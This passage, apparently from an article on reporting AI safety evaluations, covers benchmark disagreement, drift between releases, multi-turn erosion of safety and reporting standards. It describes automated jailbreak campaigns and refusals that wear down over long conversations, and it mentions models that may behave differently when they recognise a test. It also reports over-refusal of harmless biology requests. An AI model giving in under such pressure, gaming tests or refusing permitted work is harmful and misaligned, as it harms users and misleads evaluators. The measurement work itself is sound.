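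- **Length of conversation.** A tool that reads one document at a time faces single-message attacks, while a companion chatbot also faces ones that unfold over many messages.
- **Attacked or not.** In the HELM Safety results, Claude 3 Haiku came second of nine models on plain HarmBench prompts and fourth when Kaiyom and colleagues added an automated attack. GPT-4o mini moved the other way, from fourth to second.

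Results from tests of agents can be divided by type of harm or by how the model behaves. Arena, a company best known for ranking chatbots by users' votes, gave 735 dangerous requests to 15 open models working as agents in a sealed environment, five times each. The models complied in about 15% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Compliance was 18.9% for fraud and 11.6% for cyberattacks. The gap was much larger when Arena sorted runs by the model's first move. Models complied in 26.9% of runs that began with using a tool and 2.1% of runs that began with writing a reply. An evaluator can decide in advance what share of the test is fraud prompts, but not what share of runs will begin with a tool, because that depends on the model. Still, the result gives the developer a specific behaviour to work on.

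### Four ways to summarise the same results

Here are failure rates for three invented releases. The severity weights are 10 for biology, 3 for fraud and 1 for harassment.

| | Biology | Fraud | Harassment | Mean | Severity-weighted mean | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 6% | 2% | 1% | **3.0%** | 4.8% | 6% |
| Release B | 1% | 4% | 10% | 5.0% | **2.3%** | 10% |
| Release C | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% | **4%** |

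Each release is the safest by one of the three summaries. Only the first three columns, the full table, let a reader see why.

An unweighted mean lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. In an equally weighted index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 48, 96 and 68. These average 71, a B or "Good", although the index labels a score of 48 "Poor".

Severity weights make the value judgement explicit, but someone still has to choose the numbers. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. Its designers searched for weights that kept the ranking of models stable. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones.

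The formula that uses the weights also needs checking, because it may rank answers in an order that readers disagree with. *SciHazard* (2026) multiplies a request's severity, from 1 to 5, by a rating of how workable and how new the answer's harmful content is, scaled to run from ¼ to 1. A refusal scores zero. The least harmful answer to the most severe kind of request, short of a refusal, therefore scores 1.25, which is higher than the score of 1 for the most harmful answer to the mildest kind.

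A simple safeguard is to publish the result with and without the weights. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures whether medical advice leaves out vital information, reported both, and three of its hypotheses held either way.

Weights can also reflect expected use, as in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). This suits questions about the typical customer's experience, but it can be badly misleading for safety. Requests about biological weapons are a tiny share of traffic, so the model's handling of them would barely affect the score.

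Reporting the worst domain's score keeps a good average from hiding a serious weakness, but the score doesn't reflect changes in the other domains. Release A's fraud rate could triple to 6% without changing its worst-domain score. The score also counts failures in all domains as equally bad, so release B looks worst because of harassment even though it is by far the safest on biology.

### Whether test suites agree on rankings

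The choice of domains and weights would matter less if all reasonable tests ranked models the same way. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five suites (AirBench, SALAD-Bench, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and BBQ) on 26 small open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters.

The rankings differed a good deal. StableLM 2 had the best mean score on AirBench but tied for 12th on HarmBench. The published scores for the three suites reported in full give these rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation:

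| | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| AirBench and HarmBench | 0.72 |
| HarmBench and SALAD-Bench | 0.57 |
| AirBench and SALAD-Bench | 0.32 |

Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. SALAD-Bench used a different judge from the other two, and all three gave half credit to ambiguous answers, meaning those neither clearly harmful nor clearly safe. Small models produce many of these, often because they write nonsense. On HarmBench, 82% of the answers from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, were ambiguous and 1% were harmful. Counting ambiguous answers as safe ranks OPT-125M (99% safe) above Llama 3.2 3B (78%), while counting them as harmful ranks it below (17% against 59%).

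Across 16 of the models, changing the rule for scoring ambiguous answers shifted a model's rank by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench and by less than one on SimpleSafetyTests, which has short prompts and few ambiguous answers. Shaik and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of ambiguous answers separately. They also found far less ambiguity in AirBench results for models with at least 7 billion parameters, so larger models' rankings should depend less on this rule.

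Khan and Hadfield-Menell still found disagreement among somewhat larger models, most with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored every benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's judge and instructions. Changing the scoring typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9), though with 13 models this is only suggestive. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models with their refusals deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. A mid-table model adapted for finance ranged over nine places in the ranking.

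Suites therefore seem able to identify very safe and very unsafe models, but are much less reliable for comparing models that are similarly safe. One reason is that they seem to measure different things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors behind eight safety benchmarks.

### The case for a single number

A buyer has to choose one model, and a single score makes that easier than a table with 40 rows. Artificial Analysis built its index to help users and decision-makers pick a model. A single grade also reaches people who would never read a system card. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades companies rather than models, uses American school letter grades and shows the results for six domains beside them. In procurement, an official can write a minimum score, such as 80, into a contract and check that a model meets it.

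One argument against reporting by domain is that a full table of scores makes it easier to mislead. A developer with 20 domain scores can put only the three best in a press release, whereas a single total with weights fixed in advance leaves no such choice.

Buyers can each make a single decision without all using the same weights. A school and a biotechnology company should weigh harassment and biology differently, and each can do so only if the evaluator publishes the domain scores. A buyer can also set a limit for every domain before looking at any average. With a limit of 5%, only release C in the table above qualifies, although it has neither the lowest mean nor the lowest severity-weighted mean.

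*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), built around the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, lets readers make some of these choices themselves. They can average a model's results over all test conditions or use only its worst result on each item. They also set a weight w that combines the safety score s with a capability score c, on the view that an unsafe model is more dangerous if it is more capable:

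score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, and another has 70 and 30. When w = 0, only safety counts, and the first model leads 80 to 70. When w = 0.5, the second leads 70 to 57. The dashboard makes it easy to see that the ranking depends on w.

An overall score does little harm if the evaluator fixes its weights in advance, explains them and reports the domain scores beside it. If the evaluator publishes only the overall score, readers have to accept the evaluator's priorities.

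### The cost of fine division

Dividing results into more groups leaves fewer prompts in each. A release with no failures in 1,000 independent prompts has a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. Splitting the prompts evenly among ten types of harm raises the bound for each type to 3%. Splitting them again by seven languages and two input formats leaves about seven prompts in each of the 140 groups and raises the bound to 35%. Even the biology result in the opening example is uncertain, because the rise from 10% of 500 prompts to 12% of 200 has a margin of error of about ±5 points.

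Testing more domains also raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed between releases and the evaluator tests 20 independent domains at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the threshold by the number of domains, to 0.25% each, brings the overall chance back to about 5% but makes real changes harder to detect. Evaluators can reduce this tradeoff by naming a few main domains before the test and treating unexpected changes in other domains as leads to check with new prompts.

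Noise affects worst-domain scores most, because they report the highest measured failure rate, which chance can inflate. Suppose ten domains all have a true failure rate of 5% and the evaluator tests each with 100 prompts. The highest measured rate will average about 8.6%. More domains or fewer prompts would raise that figure, so two worst-domain scores are comparable only if the tests have the same number of domains and the same number of prompts in each.

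Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting each small sample and ignoring the differences between domains. It moves each domain's estimate towards the overall rate, and moves small domains furthest. A simple version is

estimate = (failures + k × overall rate) / (prompts + k)

Here k sets how strongly each domain's estimate is pulled toward the overall rate. Suppose k is 50 and the overall rate is 4%. A domain with 2 failures in 20 prompts has a raw rate of 10% and an estimate of 5.7%. A domain with 50 failures in 500 prompts has the same raw rate but an estimate of 9.5%, because it is based on many more prompts. In practice, software estimates k from how much the domains differ.

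*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes partial pooling as steadier than full pooling or no pooling, particularly when sample sizes are uneven. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes survey researchers' standard method for small subgroups, which combines partial pooling with reweighting the sample to match the population.

Partial pooling can make a small but dangerous domain look ordinary. A model may well fail more often on biology than on anything else, and pulling its estimated biology failure rate towards those for harassment and fraud assumes that it probably doesn't. The hierarchical approach to reliability avoids this by sharing information only among related subdomains, such as different kinds of biology question, and treating the broad domains as independent. Evaluators who pool should also report the raw counts, so that readers can distinguish 2 failures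 in 20 from 50 in 500.

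## What averages hide when behaviour changes

Domain scores show where a release is weak at the time of the test. To learn what an update changed, an evaluator has to compare scores over time. If one part of a model's behaviour gets safer while another gets more dangerous, the average may hardly move. Keeping the prompts fixed prevents changes in their mix from affecting the average, but real changes in behaviour can still cancel out.

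### Opposite movements between releases

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of models from four developers. Half of the prompts included an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent. Annotators then gave the answers 82,256 ratings on a five-point scale, from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". The paper's appendix gives these attack success rates:

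| | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |
| **Mean of the four** | **32% → 34%** | **31% → 33%** | **34% → 35%** |

The mean rate across the four models rose by only about 1.5 percentage points because GPT and Claude got worse by 8 and 10 points, while Pixtral and Qwen improved by 7 and 5. The Moving Target audit averaged absolute changes so that increases and decreases would not cancel out. GPT's rate rose 18 points for prompts with images but fell 4 points for text, so its overall rise would mislead a company that uses it only for text.

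The paper's main text gives different first-phase rates for GPT-4o from those in the appendix: 6.7% with images and 4.3% for text. If those main-text rates were right, GPT would have got worse on both. The published rating counts support the appendix, since 19.2% of the ratings for GPT-4o were "mildly harmful" or worse, which matches the appendix's overall rate of 19%.

The same counts show that GPT-5 also answers in a very different way:

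| Share of ratings | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Other harmless answer | 17.9% | 73.0% |
| Mildly harmful | 4.0% | 13.9% |
| Moderately harmful | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Very or extremely harmful | 9.4% | 5.5% |

GPT-4o mostly declined with a stock phrase, while GPT-5 usually engaged with the request and stayed harmless. Most of the rise in attack success came from "mildly harmful" ratings, and the most serious ratings became less common. If only responses rated "moderately harmful" or worse counted as successful attacks, GPT's rate would have fallen from 15.2% to 12.7%, while Claude's would still have risen from 5.7% to 8.2%.

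The loss of stock refusals may also explain why images and text moved in opposite directions. The study's statistical model estimates GPT-4o's chance of a stock refusal at about 83% for prompts with images and 40% for text, so image prompts had more of this protection to lose.

The annotators changed too. Seventeen people rated the first generation and 12 the second, and the statistical model includes 29 annotators, so apparently nobody rated both. Annotators disagreed most often about whether an answer was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, which is the cutoff for this attack success rate. A slightly stricter second group would have raised GPT-5's rate, though it couldn't explain the fall on text prompts. Asking the second group to rate a sample of the old answers would have measured the difference in strictness.

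OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer generations, so these rates apply to old products. The study is still a good reason to publish results for each input format separately, with refusals in their own column.

### Flips in individual requests

The score for text prompts is itself an average, and individual requests can change within it. Suppose two releases answer the same 1,000 harmful requests:

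| | New release's answer safe | New release's answer harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Old release's answer safe** | 900 | 40 |
| **Old release's answer harmful** | 40 | 20 |

Both releases gave harmful answers to 60 of the 1,000 requests, so both score 6.0%. But 40 answers improved and 40 got worse. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic for such changes, the probability that two versions treat the same request differently. Here it is 80/1,000, or 8%. This is the flip rate used for paraphrases, applied to releases instead of wordings. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a study of successive revisions to a prompt, calls the same kind of measure churn.

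Half of the drift here is improvement, so drift isn't necessarily bad. Abbas and colleagues treat it as a way to find requests that need inspection. If the 40 new failures all concern medication, for example, the update has probably broken something specific that the developer can fix. Drift also depends on how the evaluator defines an outcome. If the only outcomes are "answered" and "declined", and both versions answer a question about doses, that question won't count as drift even if only the new answer is dangerous.

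The table above could also come from two runs of the same release. Suppose 180 of the 1,000 requests each have a one-in-three chance of a harmful answer and the rest are always answered safely. On average, each run will produce 60 harmful answers. Both runs will answer harmfully on 180 × 1/9 = 20 requests, and they will differ on 180 × 4/9 = 80, with 40 in each direction. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often two runs of the same release differ before attributing changes to an update.

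Models differ in how often repeating a prompt changes the safety verdict. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times each at every temperature tested. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial help and full help. At temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of prompts got more than one verdict, and at 1.0 between 13% and 24% did. Some of this variation came from the judge rather than the models. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found no changes in verdict when they sent each prompt to DeepSeek-V3 five times at temperature zero, although 98% of the repeated answers differed in wording.

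Repeating each question many times can separate real flips from noise. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, sent 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels, questions almost never met both criteria.

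In all nine comparisons (three upgrades on three tests), the newer model did reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, with reliable gains on 11.3% of the questions and reliable losses on 8.3%. These tests measured capability, so the size of the effect may differ for refusals.

Fifty repetitions take a lot of compute. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) recommends at least three repetitions, after finding that a single answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes between versions of small open models.

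Transition counts are useful even when the average does move, because a higher refusal rate can look like an improvement in safety when most of the newly refused requests are harmless. Weidener and colleagues gave 141 biology requests to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, five times each, and took the majority outcome for each. No outcome changed between 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that 4.6 had answered and answered none that 4.6 had refused. This raised the refusal rate by 16 points, but 21 of the 23 new refusals were of harmless requests and the other two were borderline.

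*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that refusal behaviour varies less within a family of models than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, for example, over-refusal on one test rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%. But these are overall rates, so they don't show whether the two models refused the same requests.

A developer can publish the four counts in the table above for each domain without revealing any prompts. Running the old release a second time and reporting the results in the same format would show readers how much of the change between releases is noise.

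### Changes after launch

A product can change without getting a new name. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, tracks this with a test called BioTIER. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe its 542 prompts, which experts wrote by hand and sorted into three tiers:

- 249 prompts on the most dangerous subjects, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens;
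- 149 on research with potential for misuse, which a model should discuss only with verified researchers;
- 144 on harmless biology, including subjects close to the boundary.

The "refuse" score is the share of prompts in the first two tiers that a model declines, and the "permit" score is the share in the third tier that it answers. Each model gets every prompt ten times.

Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on July 2, with the same prompts and grading. These are their refuse scores:

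| | May | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 pp |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 pp |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 pp |
| **Mean** | **72.0%** | **72.2%** | **+0.2 pp** |

The mean barely changed, although three of the four models changed a great deal. Gemini became much stricter about dangerous requests. Permit scores moved by no more than about 2 points, so this added little over-refusal.

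SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's permit score rose from 37.3% on October 29 to 56.7% on November 5. That is about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts. The model's refuse score stayed near 99%. Grok 4.7's refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80% over about a month. Most other models were steady.

Both changes came from the number of requests the provider's systems blocked before the user got an answer. The software reports these blocks directly, so a change in the judge can't explain either change. This suggests that the filters around the models changed, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 mentions continued work to reduce false alarms by its safety classifiers. If a release includes its safeguards, the Opus 5.5 of late October and the Opus 5.5 of early November were different releases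 with the same name.

Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless tier, including virology and biological weapons, are deliberately close to the boundary, so a score of 37% or 57% doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 refuses about half of all ordinary biology questions. The test shows the change in behaviour more clearly than its effect on a typical student.

System cards can't capture such changes, because developers publish them at launch. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine providers publish safety comparisons between versions, but customers have no public way to confirm which results apply to the system they are using. Some model names automatically point to the newest version. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example, referred to a series of systems over 19 months.

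A dated series of scores would fill much of this gap. Each point needs the date of the run, the exact model identifier, and separate counts of the model's own refusals and the filter's blocks. Including an open model with fixed weights in every run would show whether the test itself had changed.

Frequent testing produces false alarms, just as testing many domains does. Testing ten models every week would produce about 26 false alarms a year at the usual 5% threshold, even if no model had changed. An evaluator should therefore repeat a surprising result before announcing that a safeguard has changed.

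### Changes within a conversation

Safety can also change over a few minutes, as a user keeps asking. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight models on 500 invented three-turn medical conversations. In the first turn, the user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for help with medication. Two follow-up questions pursue the same plan in other ways, for example by asking what doctors normally prescribe. The questions were fixed in advance, so they didn't adapt to the model's answers.

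An answer counted as unsafe if it helped the user carry out the plan, such as by recommending a drug or a dose. The first row gives the published rates, and the second follows from the published counts:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer at this turn | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% |
| Unsafe answer at this turn or earlier | 26.4% | 66.0% | 71.6% |

The average unsafe rate across the 12,000 answers is 47.5%, which doesn't match the rate for any of the three turns. It also hides that 71.6% of the conversations contained unsafe advice. A test with only the first turn would have found an unsafe rate of 26.4%.

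The models' ranking can also change during a conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked safer than GPT-5.4 Mini on the first turn, with 25.8% unsafe answers against 33.8%. By the end, it had given unsafe advice in 97.2% of conversations, against 80.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

The improvement from turn 2 to turn 3 is a net figure. In 651 conversations, the answer was unsafe at turn 2 but not at turn 3, while in 252 the reverse happened. Users in the first group had still received the unsafe advice at turn 2.

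GPT-4o judged all the answers. Two physicians checked 400 of the conversations and found unsafe advice in 70.5% of them, while GPT-4o found it in 66.0%, so the published rates may be slightly low. The models ran without a system prompt, and commercial health products may do better.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed much longer exchanges with three open models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal. Depending on the model and the request, the share of safe answers fell from 85–100% at the first answer to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the 51st.

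The experiment used only two harmful requests, so its thousands of conversations provide little evidence about other subjects. No human checked the automated judge. The curves can't rank the three models fairly, because each model also played the user it was talking to. Still, they suggest that a test of three or even ten turns may end before safety has stopped falling.

Evaluators can measure how well refusals last by taking the conversations that began safely and calculating the share that later failed. In the medical test, 61.4% of these conversations later failed. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate, 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 96.2%. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) applies a similar measure to agents and reports rates from 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60% for Mistral Large 3.

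Claude Opus 4.6 failed after a safe start in 48.5% of the medical conversations but only 8% of the agent runs. How long a refusal lasts evidently depends on the task and the kind of pressure. The measure also excludes conversations that were unsafe from the start, so it should be reported with the rate of unsafe first responses.

A report on conversations should therefore plot both rows of the table above for each model and type of follow-up. The type of follow-up can matter as much as the turn number. After a safe first answer, models gave unsafe advice in response to 75.5% of second questions framed as educational, but 21.5% of those about getting the medicine from a pharmacy.

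The curve can also mislead if the test stops each conversation at the first harmful answer. Suppose half of 100 conversations can never produce a harmful answer, and the other half have a 50% chance of producing one at every turn. If all the conversations continue, the expected rate is 25% at every turn. If each one stops at its first harmful answer, the expected rate among those still running falls from 25% at turn 1 to 17% at turn 2 and 10% at turn 3, although the model is no safer.

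## Putting the four properties into one safety report

No single set of prompts can give a safety score all four properties, because some of the methods for achieving them conflict. A developer has to combine several tests and decide what to give up in each.

### Where the properties conflict

A fixed regression set allows comparison across releases but becomes outdated. An adaptive campaign stays relevant, but its results also change when the attackers improve. Evaluators should run both and publish the results separately, since an average of the two would be neither comparable across releases nor up to date.

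Fixing a flaw in the judge also interrupts the series, unless the evaluator has saved the old release's answers and can grade them again.

Covering more domains and wordings with the same number of answers makes each estimate less precise. Suppose the budget allows 3,000 answers per release and the harm rate is about 4%. With 3,000 unrelated requests, the margin of error on the overall rate is about ±0.7 percentage points. Splitting them evenly across ten domains gives each domain a margin of about ±2.2 points. Sending 600 requests in five wordings each would measure sensitivity to wording better but the overall rate less precisely. Most evaluators will have to pick a few main domains and reword only some of the requests.

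Private prompts stay out of training data, but outsiders can't rerun the test or spot faulty items. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks applicants for its grants to avoid contamination and to release enough, such as open code and data, for a third party to reproduce the results. One compromise is to publish a random half of the prompts. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep private prompts and control access to them, so outsiders could check a result without the prompts becoming public.

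### One design for an invented release

A developer wants to compare release B of a chatbot with release A, both with their production safeguards. The evaluator chooses three main domains in advance and tests both releases in the same week, with the same judge:

- The regression set has 500 harmful requests in each domain, and each release answers every request once. Half of the requests, chosen at random, are public.
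- For 200 of the requests in each domain, the evaluator writes a calm rewording with the same harmful aim and a harmless twin that keeps the alarming words.
- An automated attacker runs 40 campaigns per domain against each release, revising its prompts after each refusal and stopping after 100 messages. It also attacks an open model with fixed weights, which will show next year's evaluator whether the attacker has improved.
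- People read every answer that the judge marks as harmful, and 200 answers per domain and release that it passed in the regression set.

These are the results, with A's count before the arrow and B's after it:

| | Biology | Fraud | Harassment | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, regression set (500 per domain) | 20 → 8 | 30 → 27 | 15 → 28 | 65 → 63 |
| Answers that improved / got worse | 15 / 3 | 12 / 9 | 4 / 17 | 31 / 29 |
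| Change in harm rate, pp (95% interval) | −2.4 (−4.0 to −0.8) | −0.6 (−2.4 to +1.2) | +2.6 (+0.8 to +4.4) | −0.1 (−1.1 to +0.9) |
| Harmful answers, calm rewordings (200 per domain) | 44 → 22 | 50 → 48 | 30 → 41 | 124 → 111 |
| Harmless twins refused (200 per domain) | 24 → 50 | 10 → 12 | 30 → 14 | 64 → 76 |
| Successful campaigns (40 per domain) | 24 → 10 | 34 → 33 | 36 → 37 | 94 → 80 |

The intervals come from the answers that changed. If w answers got worse and i improved among n requests,

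change = (w − i)/n ± 1.96 × √(w + i − (w − i)²/n) / n

For biology, this is (3 − 15)/500 ± 1.96 × √(18 − 144/500)/500, or −2.4 ± 1.6 percentage points.

The table counts only answers that people confirmed were harmful. Suppose people also checked a sample of the answers the judge had passed and found none harmful. The judge could still have missed harmful answers among the rest, but probably no more than five in any domain for either release. Five more harmful answers from B in biology, or from A in harassment, would not reverse the result in either domain.

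### Which sentences the table supports

The developer can write that, on requests like those tested, B gives harmful answers less often than A in biology and more often in harassment. If B were no different from A, a split as uneven as either of these would occur less than 1% of the time, which is strong enough evidence even after allowing for three domains. The biology claim has the most support, because B also did better on the calm rewordings and resisted more campaigns. In harassment, the campaigns nearly always broke both releases, so they can't show which is weaker. Limiting each campaign to ten or twenty messages might have revealed a difference.

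The developer can also write that the overall harm rate changed by no more than about one percentage point. That is true, but on its own it would hide both of the changes that matter.

The results don't support the claim that B is safer than A, because that depends on how much worse a biology failure is than a harassment failure. They also don't establish that fraud has not changed, since the interval runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 1.2.

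B is stricter than A with both the calm rewordings of dangerous biology questions and their harmless twins, but it is no better at telling them apart. Of these 400 requests, A handled 332 correctly and B handled 328. B now refuses a quarter of the harmless ones. In harassment, the developer seems to have made the opposite trade-off.

Every request in the regression set is harmful, but most requests from customers aren't, so the table also doesn't show that 1.6% of B's biology answers to customers are harmful.

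Identifying the cause of a change also takes separate evidence. In a biochemistry example from Batalis, a test shows that treated cells contain less of a protein. The test measures only the amount, so it can't show whether the cells are making less of the protein or breaking it down faster. Similarly, B's biology result could come from better training or from a stricter filter, and the evaluator would have to test the weights without the filter to find out.

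The table also can't show whether B behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance and argues that it would let people trust evaluations even as models get better at recognising them.

### What developers recommend and what they publish

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety evaluations, based on the company's own experience. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built, so the claim is only as sound as the tests. The company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety training should focus on.

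Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how likely and how severe the harm would be. This covers requests with no harmful intent, such as a question about a drug dose, where a wrong answer could hurt someone. The invented design includes no such requests, so it would miss a release that gives patients dangerous advice.

In its wellbeing guidance, Anthropic wants researchers to measure both harmful answers and over-refusal, and to include cases of different severity so that they can report each level separately. Researchers should also compare the judge with human experts, publish the level of agreement, and consider using a judge other than the models under test. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 items for single-message tests and at least 100 for tests with complex conversations. The invented regression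 set meets the 1,000-item minimum with 1,500 items, but each domain alone would fall short.

The guidance doesn't cover adaptive attackers, which is reasonable for a test about users who aren't trying to break the model. It also doesn't cover rerunning older releases, so a researcher could follow all of it and still produce a score that nobody can compare with last year's.

Government evaluators have also begun to publish advice. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* belongs to a series on good practice by public bodies in Canada, the European Union, France and Singapore. It recommends that evaluators share enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

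The most detailed check of published reports concerns chemical and biological risks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out a reporting standard for tests of whether a model has dangerous knowledge or skills in these fields. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, how the evaluators prompted the model, the results, a baseline for comparison and the interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

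Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because some criteria are alternatives to one another, there were 23 to count. Sixteen were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing fully how the evaluators prompted the model, and stating what results would have changed the conclusion.

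Individual tests did worse than those totals suggest. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Each company also left out information that another included. On a test of virology skills, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals.

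An omission in OpenAI's report hid a real difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct option. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have been saturated, and readers of OpenAI's report had no way to tell.

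These reports date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time. STREAM covers tests of what a model can do, so it doesn't show how well companies report refusals or attack success rates.

Kaur offers a template for those. It has 22 fields, which the developer fills in for each type of harm whenever a test finds no harmful answers. The main ones are:

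- what counts as one trial, with the exact number of trials and of harmful results;
- the number of answers per prompt, and how strongly results for related prompts are correlated;
- the upper bound on the harm rate;
- the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, chosen beforehand, and its power to detect it;
- how often the attack works on a model known to be unsafe and on an acceptable one;
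- whether the result holds for reworded prompts and for kinds of attack that the developer kept out of training;
- the strongest claim that the test supports.

Another field in the report states how much evidence the developer requires, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator then needs enough evidence to move the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of safety. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, 915 prompts without a harmful response are enough. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the regulator needs 92,097 such prompts.

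The template has no field for the judge's error rates, and it describes only one model at a time. It also has no field for over-refusal, so a model that refuses everything could get an excellent report. The invented table fills these gaps but lacks Kaur's test, which runs the attacker on a model known to be unsafe.

Kaur also reviewed nine public documents from leading developers, published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in all nine included both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. That result must be Claude 2's 4 of 328 prompts, since its model card was among the nine. None gave the correlation between related results. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it is too old to describe current system cards. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 card gives a margin of error for its harmless response rate.

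Reporting more numbers wouldn't satisfy every critic. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even when a model scores high on tests of dangerous skills. Kaur's field for the strongest claim the test supports addresses this by requiring the developer to write that claim next to the evidence for it.

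### Cost and help to attackers

Much of the work for this report is already done by the time the developer writes it. Kaur points out that developers hold most of the template's data when they finish testing, and publishing exact counts takes no extra work. Reed and colleagues found that some of the missing details could be filled in just by summarising the paper that introduced the test.

New measurements take work. The invented design needs 5,400 answers to prompts, up to 24,000 attack messages against the two releases, and about 1,800 human readings, which take 60 hours at two minutes each. A large developer easily has the resources for this, but time before a launch is often short. A small outside evaluator may not have the resources to run the attack campaigns, but could still publish the regression set's results with counts and intervals.

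The worry about attackers is more justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives outside evaluators deep access, and they publish their evidence and conclusions. A team at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has access similar to an employee's.

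STREAM also allows for details that developers withhold for security reasons. Reed and colleagues count such a detail as reported if a third party has checked it and publicly vouches for it. They suggest publishing a single example question after removing sensitive parts such as the name of a pathogen, since one question reveals little to an attacker and barely contaminates the test.

The invented table shows that harassment is a weak spot in release B, but it doesn't show how to break the release. An attacker could find the weak spot without the table, since B gives a harmful answer to about one in 18 of the harassment requests as written. The prompts that succeeded in the campaigns would show how to break B, so the developer should keep them private at least until it has fixed the weakness.

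### When the score becomes a target

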